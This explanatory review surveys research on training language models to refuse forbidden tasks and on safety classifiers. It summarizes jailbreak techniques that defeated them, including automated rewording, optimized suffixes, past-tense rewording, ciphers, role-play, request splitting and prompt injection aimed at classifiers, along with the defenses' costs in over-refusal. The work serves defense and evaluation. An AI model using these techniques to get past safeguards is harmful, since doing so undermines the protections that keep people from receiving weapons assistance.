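| Test | Before fine-tuning | 11% attacks | 15% attacks | 16% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected jailbreaks | 4.36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 0.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
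| Indirect question, ten replies each | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Optimized suffixes | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused | Not given | 2% | 2.7% | 4.3% |

The fine-tuning stopped the attacks that resembled its examples. Automated rewriting produced many of HarmBench's attacks, so PAIR's prompts were similar to those the models had just learned to refuse. Before fine-tuning, the researchers' own classifier flagged 338 replies to PAIR's prompts. Afterwards, it flagged one across all three versions, and that was a false positive.

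The indirect question instead looked like an ordinary question about a serious subject, and most of the training data taught the models to answer ordinary questions. The researchers also checked that their models would still explain why harmful things are bad, and questions asking for such explanations can be hard to tell from indirect requests for help. An obvious remedy is to add reworded requests to the training data, but this covers only rewordings similar to the ones included.

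The indirect question seems to work better as the share of attacks in the training rises, but ten replies are too few to establish that. Five failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The replies do show that the question still worked at least some of the time on all three versions.

Optimized suffixes (text found by an automated search and added to the prompt, as in GCG) failed only against the version trained with 16% attacks, and even that version gave one borderline answer. Its training included no more attacks than the 15% version's, but about half as many harmless look-alikes. That may be why it was harder to break and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues suspected that a better-tuned search would have broken it too.

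It may be wrong to call any of this training task-specific, because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the training attacks. The main text lists bomb-making among their subjects, but the appendix specifically excludes it and lists subjects such as cybercrime and graphic violence. The appendix describes the data in more detail and is probably right. If so, the models learned to refuse certain styles of attack on other subjects, and then also refused bomb-making requests in the same styles. The study would then never have trained a model against bomb-making itself, and a developer who did so might do better on the indirect question.

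Wang and colleagues also did not test the same defenses, under the same strict standard, on a broad ban covering a long list of tasks. Their results show that narrowing the ban was not enough to make these defenses reliable, but not how much it helped.

### A classifier that reads the whole conversation

A safety classifier can catch a harmful answer when the model fails to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested five existing classifier setups. Two used Meta's Llama Guard 2, one with a short prompt and one with a long prompt, and read both the request and the reply. The other three came from HarmBench and read only the reply.

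A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it blocks. Any classifier can stop every jailbreak if the developer sets that threshold low enough, so the useful measure is what this costs ordinary users. Let $s(z)$ be the score for a conversation $z$, $J$ the set of successful jailbreaks, and $B$ a set of ordinary requests. The threshold $\tau$ that just catches every jailbreak, and the share $R$ of ordinary requests that it also blocks, are

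$$\tau = \min_{z \in J} s(z), \qquad R = \Pr_{b \sim B}\left[s(b) \geq \tau\right]$$

If even one successful jailbreak gets the lowest possible score, $R$ is 100%, because the classifier would have to block everything. The researchers counted a defense as broken when $R$ exceeded 5%.

All five easily stopped the collected jailbreaks. Only one, a HarmBench classifier that ran on GPT-4o, coped with the indirect question, and it blocked 0.24% of ordinary requests in doing so. The same classifier would have had to block 100% of ordinary requests to stop *prompt injection*, in which the text under review contains instructions meant for the classifier. The other four, which ran on weaker models, would have had to block between 31% and 65%. Wang and colleagues concluded that greater capability had introduced a new weakness, as Wei and colleagues had found with Base64.

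The researchers' own design was a *transcript classifier*, which judges the request and the reply together. It also ran on GPT-4o. It put the conversation in capital letters between random markers so that GPT-4o could distinguish the conversation from its instructions. GPT-4o then filled in a written checklist, starting with whether anyone was trying to manipulate the review. An ordinary program blocked the reply if any answer was "yes" or if the checklist was not filled in as expected.

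The classifier also blocked replies that fell well short of the rubric's definition of harm. An earlier version, tuned to flag only replies that clearly met the definition, had missed the answers to the indirect question. The final version flagged help with any single part of the task and caught those answers. The researchers called this a "factor of safety", a term from engineering. Anthropic's "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5 works on the same principle.

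This classifier withstood PAIR, the indirect question, prompt injection and optimized suffixes, while blocking 0.12% of ordinary requests. It failed the easiest test, in which one of the 321 collected jailbreaks consistently got past it. The other five classifiers all caught that jailbreak. Because the classifier uses a checklist, it has no threshold to lower, so the share of ordinary requests it blocked was recorded as 100% for that test.

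The score of 100% is arguably the right figure to use, though it is harsher than one failure in 321, because the successful jailbreak was already public and anyone who wanted help with a bomb would need only that one. Wang and colleagues blamed the failure on the limits of writing a classifier's instructions by hand, and expected that fine-tuning the classifier on examples would help.

The researchers had also put the defended model on a public web page and invited people to break it. In more than 3,000 attempts, participants found six attacks that worked, including an indirect one. The researchers used these to improve the classifier's instructions, so the six attacks succeeded against an unfinished version of the system.

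The 0.12% probably understates how often the classifier would block legitimate requests from the users it affects most. The ordinary requests came from AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions. Mining engineers and pyrotechnicians ask questions much closer to bomb-making, and a classifier with a large safety margin will block more of them.

### Training the classifier on a written constitution

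In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) followed the suggestion to use fine-tuning. They targeted help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These requests are a small part of what a model can be asked, though they don't include ordinary bombs.

The *constitution* is a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes thousands of requests and replies of both kinds. Other steps translate and paraphrase them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. The researchers then fine-tune language models on the resulting data and a pool of harmless conversations. To change what is forbidden, a developer edits the list and repeats the process.

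The system has one classifier for the request and another for the reply. The reply classifier has to work while the text is still appearing on the user's screen, so after every token it estimates whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\left(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\right)$$

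Here $y$ is 1 if the whole reply of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate after the first $T'$ tokens. The sum penalizes wrong estimates at every point in the reply. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the classifier good at predicting text. When the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops.

The aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, here those that work on the great majority of questions in the domain. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of a usable answer at each of ten steps and needs all ten. The chance of getting through is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. (Sharma and colleagues offer a more careful model of this kind, and stress that it is only an illustration.)

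### Whether it held

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. Of the 405 people invited, 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody managed it, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nine of the 113 reports met that standard on more than six questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

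This time, language models graded each answer against a list of expected details, and participants exploited that. The best reports mostly relied on very long answers, which gained points for their length, or on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. The grading therefore probably made the classifiers look weaker than they were. On the other hand, the prototype should have been hard to break because it was too strict to sell, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

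The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons alone that used less computing power and refused fewer requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public announcement of the work, reports that 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computing power required rose by 23.7%.

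The researchers kept only prompts that worked on an unrestricted model, so the 86% is not the rate at which Claude failed in everyday use. But a second comparison also found that safety training alone added little protection. On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, an unrestricted model gave harmful answers 16% of the time and a safety-trained one 14%. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore provided nearly all the protection in this domain.

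Sharma and colleagues also tried the improved method with the constitution for all four kinds of weapon, and about 1.74% of ordinary traffic triggered it. The comparison with 0.38 points is rough because the two figures measure slightly different things. Still, it provides the kind of evidence the bomb study lacked, and it suggests that a narrower ban affects ordinary users less.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be universal. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. The most successful approaches were ciphers, role-play, replacing suspicious words with harmless ones, and prompt injection.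 Role-play and word substitution are ordinary prompting, but the winners arrived at them through days of repeated trials. They also had an automatic grader that showed how close they were, which a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do in a real product.

### Reading both sides again

Wang and colleagues had judged the request and the reply together. The 2025 system used a separate classifier for each, and attackers exploited this separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack. One splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The other has the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless when read without the request.

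These disguises make the model less accurate. Two such attacks cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other, a relative loss, or "jailbreak tax", of 56% and 34%. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the gap between the two suggests that an attacker could find a version that reduces accuracy even less.

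Their first change was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply as it is generated, together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the large classifier. A false alarm from the small classifier therefore no longer causes a refusal by itself.

In the final design, the first stage is a *probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's own internal activations:

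$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\right)$$

The vector $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, training determines $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The guarded model has already computed $\psi_t$ to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. It also makes different mistakes from an ordinary classifier. When the probe flags something as suspicious, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, the system runs the larger classifier and combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

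Testers attacked each design with eight questions about weapons. A flaw counted as high-risk if an attack got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gave.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
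| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the original. The same summary reports an 87% fall in refusals, which compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The fall is just under a third when the comparison is with the rebuilt 2025 design in the table.

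The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. At the rate for the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The classifiers were also tested on different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed partway through. The exchange classifier is probably harder to fool, because there is a clear reason why it should be, but the counts alone are weak evidence for this.

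No tester in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but that result depends on who was testing. The program's testers had also found none for the two-stage design without the probe, yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed the attack and responded with new mitigations.

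### How narrow the ban is in practice

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost every question about biology, because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, as they do with Fable's cyber classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests.

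Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists cannot use Fable for much of their work. Anthropic blocks these whole fields of research to prevent help with weapons. The bomb study's classifier was also broader than the harm it targeted, though on a much smaller scale, because it flagged any single part of the task.

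In a more recent use of the transcript idea, the model reviews its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's replies with a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation so far. On Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flags 1% of harmless conversations. That false alarm rate would be far too high for a system that blocks replies, given that Cunningham and colleagues got refusals down to 0.05%, but it is more tolerable when the flag only helps people decide which conversations to review.

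These classifiers protect only the traffic they run on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors talked to Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging.

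## Training refusals on reworded requests

Training a model to refuse reworded requests might stop it from answering the indirect question in the bomb-making study. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already tried this kind of training in 2024 with one of the simplest rewordings, putting the forbidden request into the past tense. A user of the assistant that must not discuss cooking, for example, would ask how people used to make omelettes instead of how to make one.

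### The past-tense gap

The researchers took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one in the past tense up to 20 times. An attack on a request counted as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one reply unsafe. For comparison, they repeated the test with the future tense.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
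| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Part of the rise comes from having 20 tries, but most of GPT-4o's was already there after one. These models are all old, so the rates are history. What still matters is how poorly resistance to one attack predicted resistance to another. R2D2's developers had trained it specifically against GCG, the automated search for added text, and it did worst of all. (It also answered 23% of direct requests, so its refusals were weak to begin with.)

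GPT-4o is a clearer example because it resisted GCG, the published attack, much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but resisted the new past-tense attack somewhat worse. GCG text optimized on a different model worked on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% with GPT-4o. According to the same judge, rewording requests in the past tense worked on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o.

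Nobody knows exactly why the past tense worked so well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the models treat questions about history as harmless, or that the models' refusal data contained more requests about future and hypothetical events. They note that refusals often carry over from English to other languages, perhaps because a model represents the same idea similarly in each language but has to represent different tenses differently. They did not test these explanations.

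The attack worked nearly every time on hacking and fraud, and less often on harassment and sexual content, where single words tend to reveal what the request is for. This is a problem for a developer who wants a model to refuse one technical task, since harmless requests usually share that task's vocabulary.

Two early reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-mini and o1-preview, did no better, at 84% and 78%, although their answers were often less specific. OpenAI also ran a separate safety classifier on incoming requests, which blocked 78% of the direct ones on average but only 27% of those in the past tense.

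### Closing it

Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse requests reworded in the past tense. They trained it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They also included ordinary conversations in the training data, from roughly 19,000 when refusals made up 2% of the data to about 900 when refusals made up 30%. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal as the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that the model declined.

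| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Fewer than 400 examples closed the gap or nearly closed it, since zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the model declined more than a fifth of the harmless requests, but Llama 3 8B declined 19% of them without any such training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. The mix also did not deliberately include harmless questions on the same topics.

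The 50 test requests were new to the model, but they were reworded in the past tense, as in its training. The experiment therefore shows that the refusal spread to new subjects, but not whether it spread to new wordings, because the retrained models were not tested on any other rewording, not even the future tense. A developer can easily fix a known weakness, but the fix does not help find the next one, just as GPT-4o's resistance to GCG did not indicate how it would handle the past tense.

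### Training a model to agree with itself

Adding rewordings one kind at a time also means supplying a suitable refusal for each. *Consistency training* takes the refusals from the model itself, by training it to respond to a disguised request as it does to the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it in this way:

1. Collect plain harmful requests and make disguised versions of each, for example by adding role-play or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones.
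2. Put both versions to the model, and keep the pairs where it refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one.
3. Save the model's refusal of the plain request.
4. Fine-tune the model to give that refusal when it receives the disguised request.

These steps produced between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. If the developer later changes what the model should refuse, repeating the steps produces refusals that follow the new policy, whereas training on an old dataset would reinforce the old one.

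The method can only extend a refusal that the model already has. A developer who wanted to stop a model discussing cooking would first have to make it refuse plain cooking questions. None of the four steps requires harmful requests, so the method should suit a task-specific refusal, but Irpan and colleagues tested it only on a broad range of harms.

On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the training cut attack success from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of jailbreaks and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. The test included some kinds of jailbreak that the training had not. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set of these requests and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Irpan and colleagues had left such requests out of the training to study the method by itself, and they expect that adding them would fix most of this drop.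 A variant that matched the model's internal activations instead of its words still answered 95.2% of the second set of harmless requests, but it left attack success on the first set of jailbreaks at 52.2%.

#### Training on the model's current answers

Fine-tuning on saved refusals may teach a model to memorize the wording of its examples. That is the argument of Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, and their method replaces the last two steps. It uses two copies of the model, a *student* that changes and a *teacher* that stays fixed. The student receives the disguised request and writes its own answer. The teacher receives the plain request and works out how likely it would have been to write that same answer, token by token. Training reduces the difference

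$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the disguised request, $x$ the plain one, $y_t$ the answer's $t$-th token, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 60%, and the teacher would have given that word 0.1%. Then $\delta_t$ is $\ln 600$, or about 6.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student begins with an apology that the teacher also finds likely, $\delta_t$ is near zero and little changes. Because the student writes new answers at every step, the training always works on the mistakes it is making at that point. This is what "on-policy" means.

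Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests disguised as role-play, and tested them on 100 different requests. Fixed jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training, and at most about 4% after either kind of consistency training. To compare the two methods further, they trained an attacking model against each defended model, using 15 of the test requests, and gave it up to 40 tries at each of 83 others. The table shows how often this adaptive attack succeeded, with 95% ranges.

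| Model | No defense | Saved refusals | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% (88.3–98.1) | 16.9% (10.3–26.3) | 0% (0–4.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% (95.6–100) | 12.0% (6.7–20.8) | 1.2% (0.2–6.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% (86.7–97.4) | 0% (0–4.4) | 0% (0–4.4) |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives about 12% and 4% for saved refusals on the two Qwen models, and does not explain the discrepancy.)

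Resisting 40 tailored attempts is a much stronger result than the past-tense repair. But the attacker started from examples of the same role-play style that the models had been trained on, so the test shows little about whether they would resist ciphers, translation or a plain change of tense.

The training also cost the models some ability, and how much varied widely:

| Model and test | Before | Saved refusals | On-policy |
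|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, graduate-level science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, competition mathematics | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, graduate-level science | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, following instructions | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

The word "minimal" in the paper's title fairly describes the loss in mathematics for gpt-oss-20b, but not for Qwen3-8B, which lost over a quarter of its accuracy. A loss that large would make the method a failure as a way of keeping a model away from one task, however well the refusal held.

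The table also shows that one of the perfect defenses came from a model that had mostly stopped giving usable answers to anything. After training on saved refusals, gpt-oss-20b stopped every adaptive attack, but it scored 3.5% on a four-choice science test, where guessing would get 25%.

### Building several refusals into one model

Consistency training still needs examples of disguised requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tries to make refusals harder to bypass without such examples. It starts from evidence that a model's refusals often depend on a single direction in its internal activations, which many jailbreaks weaken. The paper calls such a model *fail-open*, like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. A *fail-closed* model would keep refusing after losing one of its refusal mechanisms.

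Their training runs in rounds. In each, they find a direction that the model currently uses to refuse, remove it along with all those found earlier, and train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests anyway. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the $k$ directions found so far, the model has to refuse using only

$$h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

in place of its normal activations $h$. For 4,700 harmless requests, they remove nothing and train the model to stay close to its original answers. They ran ten rounds and kept the version that did best on a separate set of harmful requests.

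In tests on 200 harmful requests, the results varied by attack and model. This table compares Llama 3 8B, where the method worked best, with Gemma 2 9B, where it worked least well. 95% ranges are in brackets.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Gemma 2 9B before | Gemma 2 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized added text (GCG) | 17.5% | 1.0% (0.3–3.6) | 40.0% | 1.0% (0.3–3.6) |
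| Evolved role-play text (AutoDAN) | 0% | 0% (0–1.9) | 81.0% | 0.5% (0.1–2.8) |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 18.5% | 1.5% (0.5–4.3) | 32.0% | 3.0% (1.4–6.4) |
| Hand-written templates | 3.1% | 0% (0–0.2) | 47.1% | 1.2% (0.8–1.7) |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 3.2% | 0.1% (0–0.2) | 2.9% | 0.1% (0.1–0.2) |
| Reversed word order (FlipAttack) | 23.0% | 0.5% (0.1–2.8) | 82.0% | 21.5% (16.4–27.7) |

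Persuasive rewording is the closest of these to the past-tense attack. It rarely worked even before the training, so the fall to 0.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. The result for PAIR is better evidence, because PAIR adapted its prompts to each defended model and still succeeded at most 4% of the time on any of the five models tested. Gemma 2 9B remained vulnerable to reversed word order. Coalson and Hong suggest that a more capable model may be better at unscrambling the text, but the larger Qwen2.5-14B complied only 3% of the time.

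Averaged over five models and six attacks, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time against the new method and 2.1% against the best rival method, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its activations. The 95% range for that difference runs from 0.89 points in favor of the new method to almost zero, so the difference could be due to chance. The new models also answered more harmless requests (88.5% against 77.6%). Half of that score comes from 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from a benchmark that also supplied 200 of the training requests, so it may be inflated.

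There is good evidence that the refusals had become redundant. Harmful requests succeeded only 1% of the time when all ten directions were removed from Llama 3 8B at once. The same removal raised the rate to 97% in a version whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round. However, only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful requests, so the later rounds may have produced a kind of refusal that the method cannot detect.

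More determined attackers could still get harmful answers. When Coalson and Hong allowed 7,200 random variations of each request, 14% of requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B and 12% on Gemma 2 2B, down from 98% and 82%. Llama 3 8B, on which the six attacks had succeeded an average of 0.5% of the time, gave harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time when the testers wrote the first few words of its reply. Ordinary chat users usually can't do that, but the result shows that the refusal depended heavily on how the answer began. Coalson and Hong tested no reasoning models, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to most current products.

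### Why a high refusal rate is not robustness

A language model does not have one fixed answer to a prompt. It gives a probability to every possible continuation, and a test usually looks at only one or a few of them. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measure what such a test misses. They define the *harmful reachability* of a prompt $x$ as the total probability of all the continuations that a judge would call harmful:

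$$R(x) = \sum_{y \in B(x)} p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model continues the prompt $x$ with $y$, and $B(x)$ is the set of continuations, all of one fixed length, that the judge labels harmful. If a model refuses 72% of the time and complies 28% of the time, its harmful reachability is 0.28. A tester who looked only at its most likely answer would record a refusal and give the model a perfect score.

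Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, first asked directly and then placed in 18 jailbreak templates. Attack success on the direct requests was 0% for all four models when each gave its most likely answer.

| Model | Attack success, direct | Reachability, direct | Highest reachability, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
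| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

The four scores were identical, but reachability differed by a factor of a hundred. A user who regenerated the answer ten times would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one harmful reply at a reachability of 0.211, and about a 2% chance at 0.002.

These numbers are approximations, since no computer could add up every continuation. Kapoor and colleagues followed at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps. Eight tokens are too few for a set of instructions, so the measure mainly reflects how likely the model is to start complying. They also sampled 100 full answers to each of 540 disguised prompts per model, and prompts with higher reachability still tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

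Reachability on direct requests doesn't measure robustness to rewording either. Mistral 7B was by far the worst of the four models on direct requests, but both Qwen models were worse than it under the templates. A developer who has trained a model to refuse one task would also have to measure reachability on reworded requests, and the result would apply only to the rewordings tried.

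## Models restricted to a few permitted tasks

A developer who forbids one task has to anticipate the many ways a user might ask for it. The opposite design is to list what the model may do and have it refuse everything else. Companies often want this for ordinary commercial reasons, such as keeping a shopping assistant from giving coding advice. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call it *scoping*. If $Q$ is the set of all possible requests and $D$ the permitted ones, a scoped model $f$ should behave like this:

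$$f(q) = \begin{cases} \text{a good answer} & \text{if } q \in D \\ \text{a refusal} & \text{if } q \in Q \setminus D \end{cases}$$

Restricting a model to a few permitted tasks might be easier than forbidding one task, because the developer can describe the permitted tasks $D$ and collect examples from all of them. The model also refuses by default, so a disguised request has to look like one of those tasks, whereas a request for a single forbidden task can be disguised as any other task.

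Restricting a model this way is hard because there is no limit to what it must refuse ($Q \setminus D$). Training can include only a handful of refused tasks, and the developer has to hope that the refusal spreads to the rest. General refusal training doesn't help much, because most of the requests to refuse are harmless ones that the model has learned to answer.

### Five ways to restrict a model

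Yunis and colleagues, most of them at IBM, trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and IBM's Granite 7B. They sorted tasks into ten categories. Seven could be permitted or refused in training: judging the sentiment of a text, detecting toxic language, summarizing, filling in missing text, writing stories, continuing dialogues, and working out the result of a described function. Question answering and general requests, such as asking for a recipe, appeared only in the tests. School mathematics also appeared only in the tests, except in experiments that permitted several tasks at once. Training normally used 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 refused ones.

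The simplest method was a system prompt that named the permitted tasks and told the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." The other four methods kept this prompt and added training.

Supervised fine-tuning paired each request for a permitted task with a correct answer and every other request with the same short refusal. Preference training (DPO) used both replies for every request, with the correct answer marked as better for permitted tasks and the refusal marked as better for the others.

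The probe left the language model unchanged. It averaged each layer's activations over the whole request and passed the result to a small neural network trained to accept or reject requests. The language model wrote an answer only if the probe accepted the request.

*Circuit Breakers*, a method from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests. Its developers designed it to stop harmful output, on the theory that a model needs much the same internal representation to produce that output whatever prompt the attacker uses. Yunis and colleagues adapted it to scoping with two training losses:

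$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{permit}} = \left\lVert r_0(q) - r(q) \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = \max\left\{0, \cos\left(r_0(q), r(q)\right)\right\}$$

Here $r_0(q)$ is the original model's representation of request $q$ at chosen layers, and $r(q)$ is the representation in the model under training. The first loss keeps the representations of permitted requests close to the originals. The second pushes the representations of refused requests until they are perpendicular to the originals, and the model can then no longer write sensibly about those requests. When asked for a letter to a younger self, one model trained this way repeated "words" and "TV" over and over. The researchers counted such repetition as a refusal, but a company would have to detect it and show the customer something better.

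They also tried fine-tuning a model first and then applying Circuit Breakers.

### Refusing tasks outside the training data

The 2024 version of the study, by Yunis, Huo and colleagues, includes full results for Mistral. In the table below, sentiment analysis is the only permitted task. The first two columns are for training with six refused categories. The last three give the average refusal rate on question answering, school mathematics and general requests as the number of refused categories in training rises from one to six. None of these three kinds of request was in the training data for these results.

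| Method | Score on permitted task (0 to 1) | Permitted requests refused | Unseen tasks refused, 1 category | 5 categories | 6 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.59 | 10% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0% | 39% | 68% | 68% |
| DPO | 0.61 | 2% | 82% | 98% | 98% |
| Probe | Not scored | 21% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.59 | 10% | 74% | 99% | 66% |
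| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 0.91 | 0% | 94% | 84% | 99% |

The system prompt alone was clearly inadequate. Newer models follow instructions better, but *OffTopicEval* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of whether assistants stick to their intended use, found that even the strongest models it tested were far from reliable. Two additions to the prompt helped substantially without any training.

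Training on a wider variety of refused tasks usually helped. When summarization was the only refused task in training, fine-tuning made Mistral refuse unseen tasks less often than the system prompt did, presumably because fine-tuning also trained it to give answers. The probe improved most, from 28% to 100%, though it refused a fifth of permitted requests.

Circuit Breakers did well when the training data had little variety, but its results were unstable. Its refusal rate fell from 99% to 66% when the researchers added a sixth category. In another experiment, the rate was about 99% with 256 or 1,024 training requests but 52% with 512, which is no better than the system prompt. A developer could therefore lose a good result after a small change to the training data.

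The two versions of the study reach different conclusions about fine-tuning. The 2024 version called it "quite poor" and favored Circuit Breakers. The 2026 version, which compared all three models, found fine-tuning much stronger when the refused tasks were varied and recommends starting with fine-tuning or a probe. The Mistral results only partly support this. When summarization was the permitted task, fine-tuning's refusal rate on unseen tasks rose from 49% with one refused category to 89% with six. When the permitted task was working out functions, the rate reached only 21%.

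Larger models generally did better in a comparison of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the probe performed especially poorly on the small ones. Yunis and colleagues suggest that small models pack information into fewer dimensions, making it harder for a simple probe to separate.

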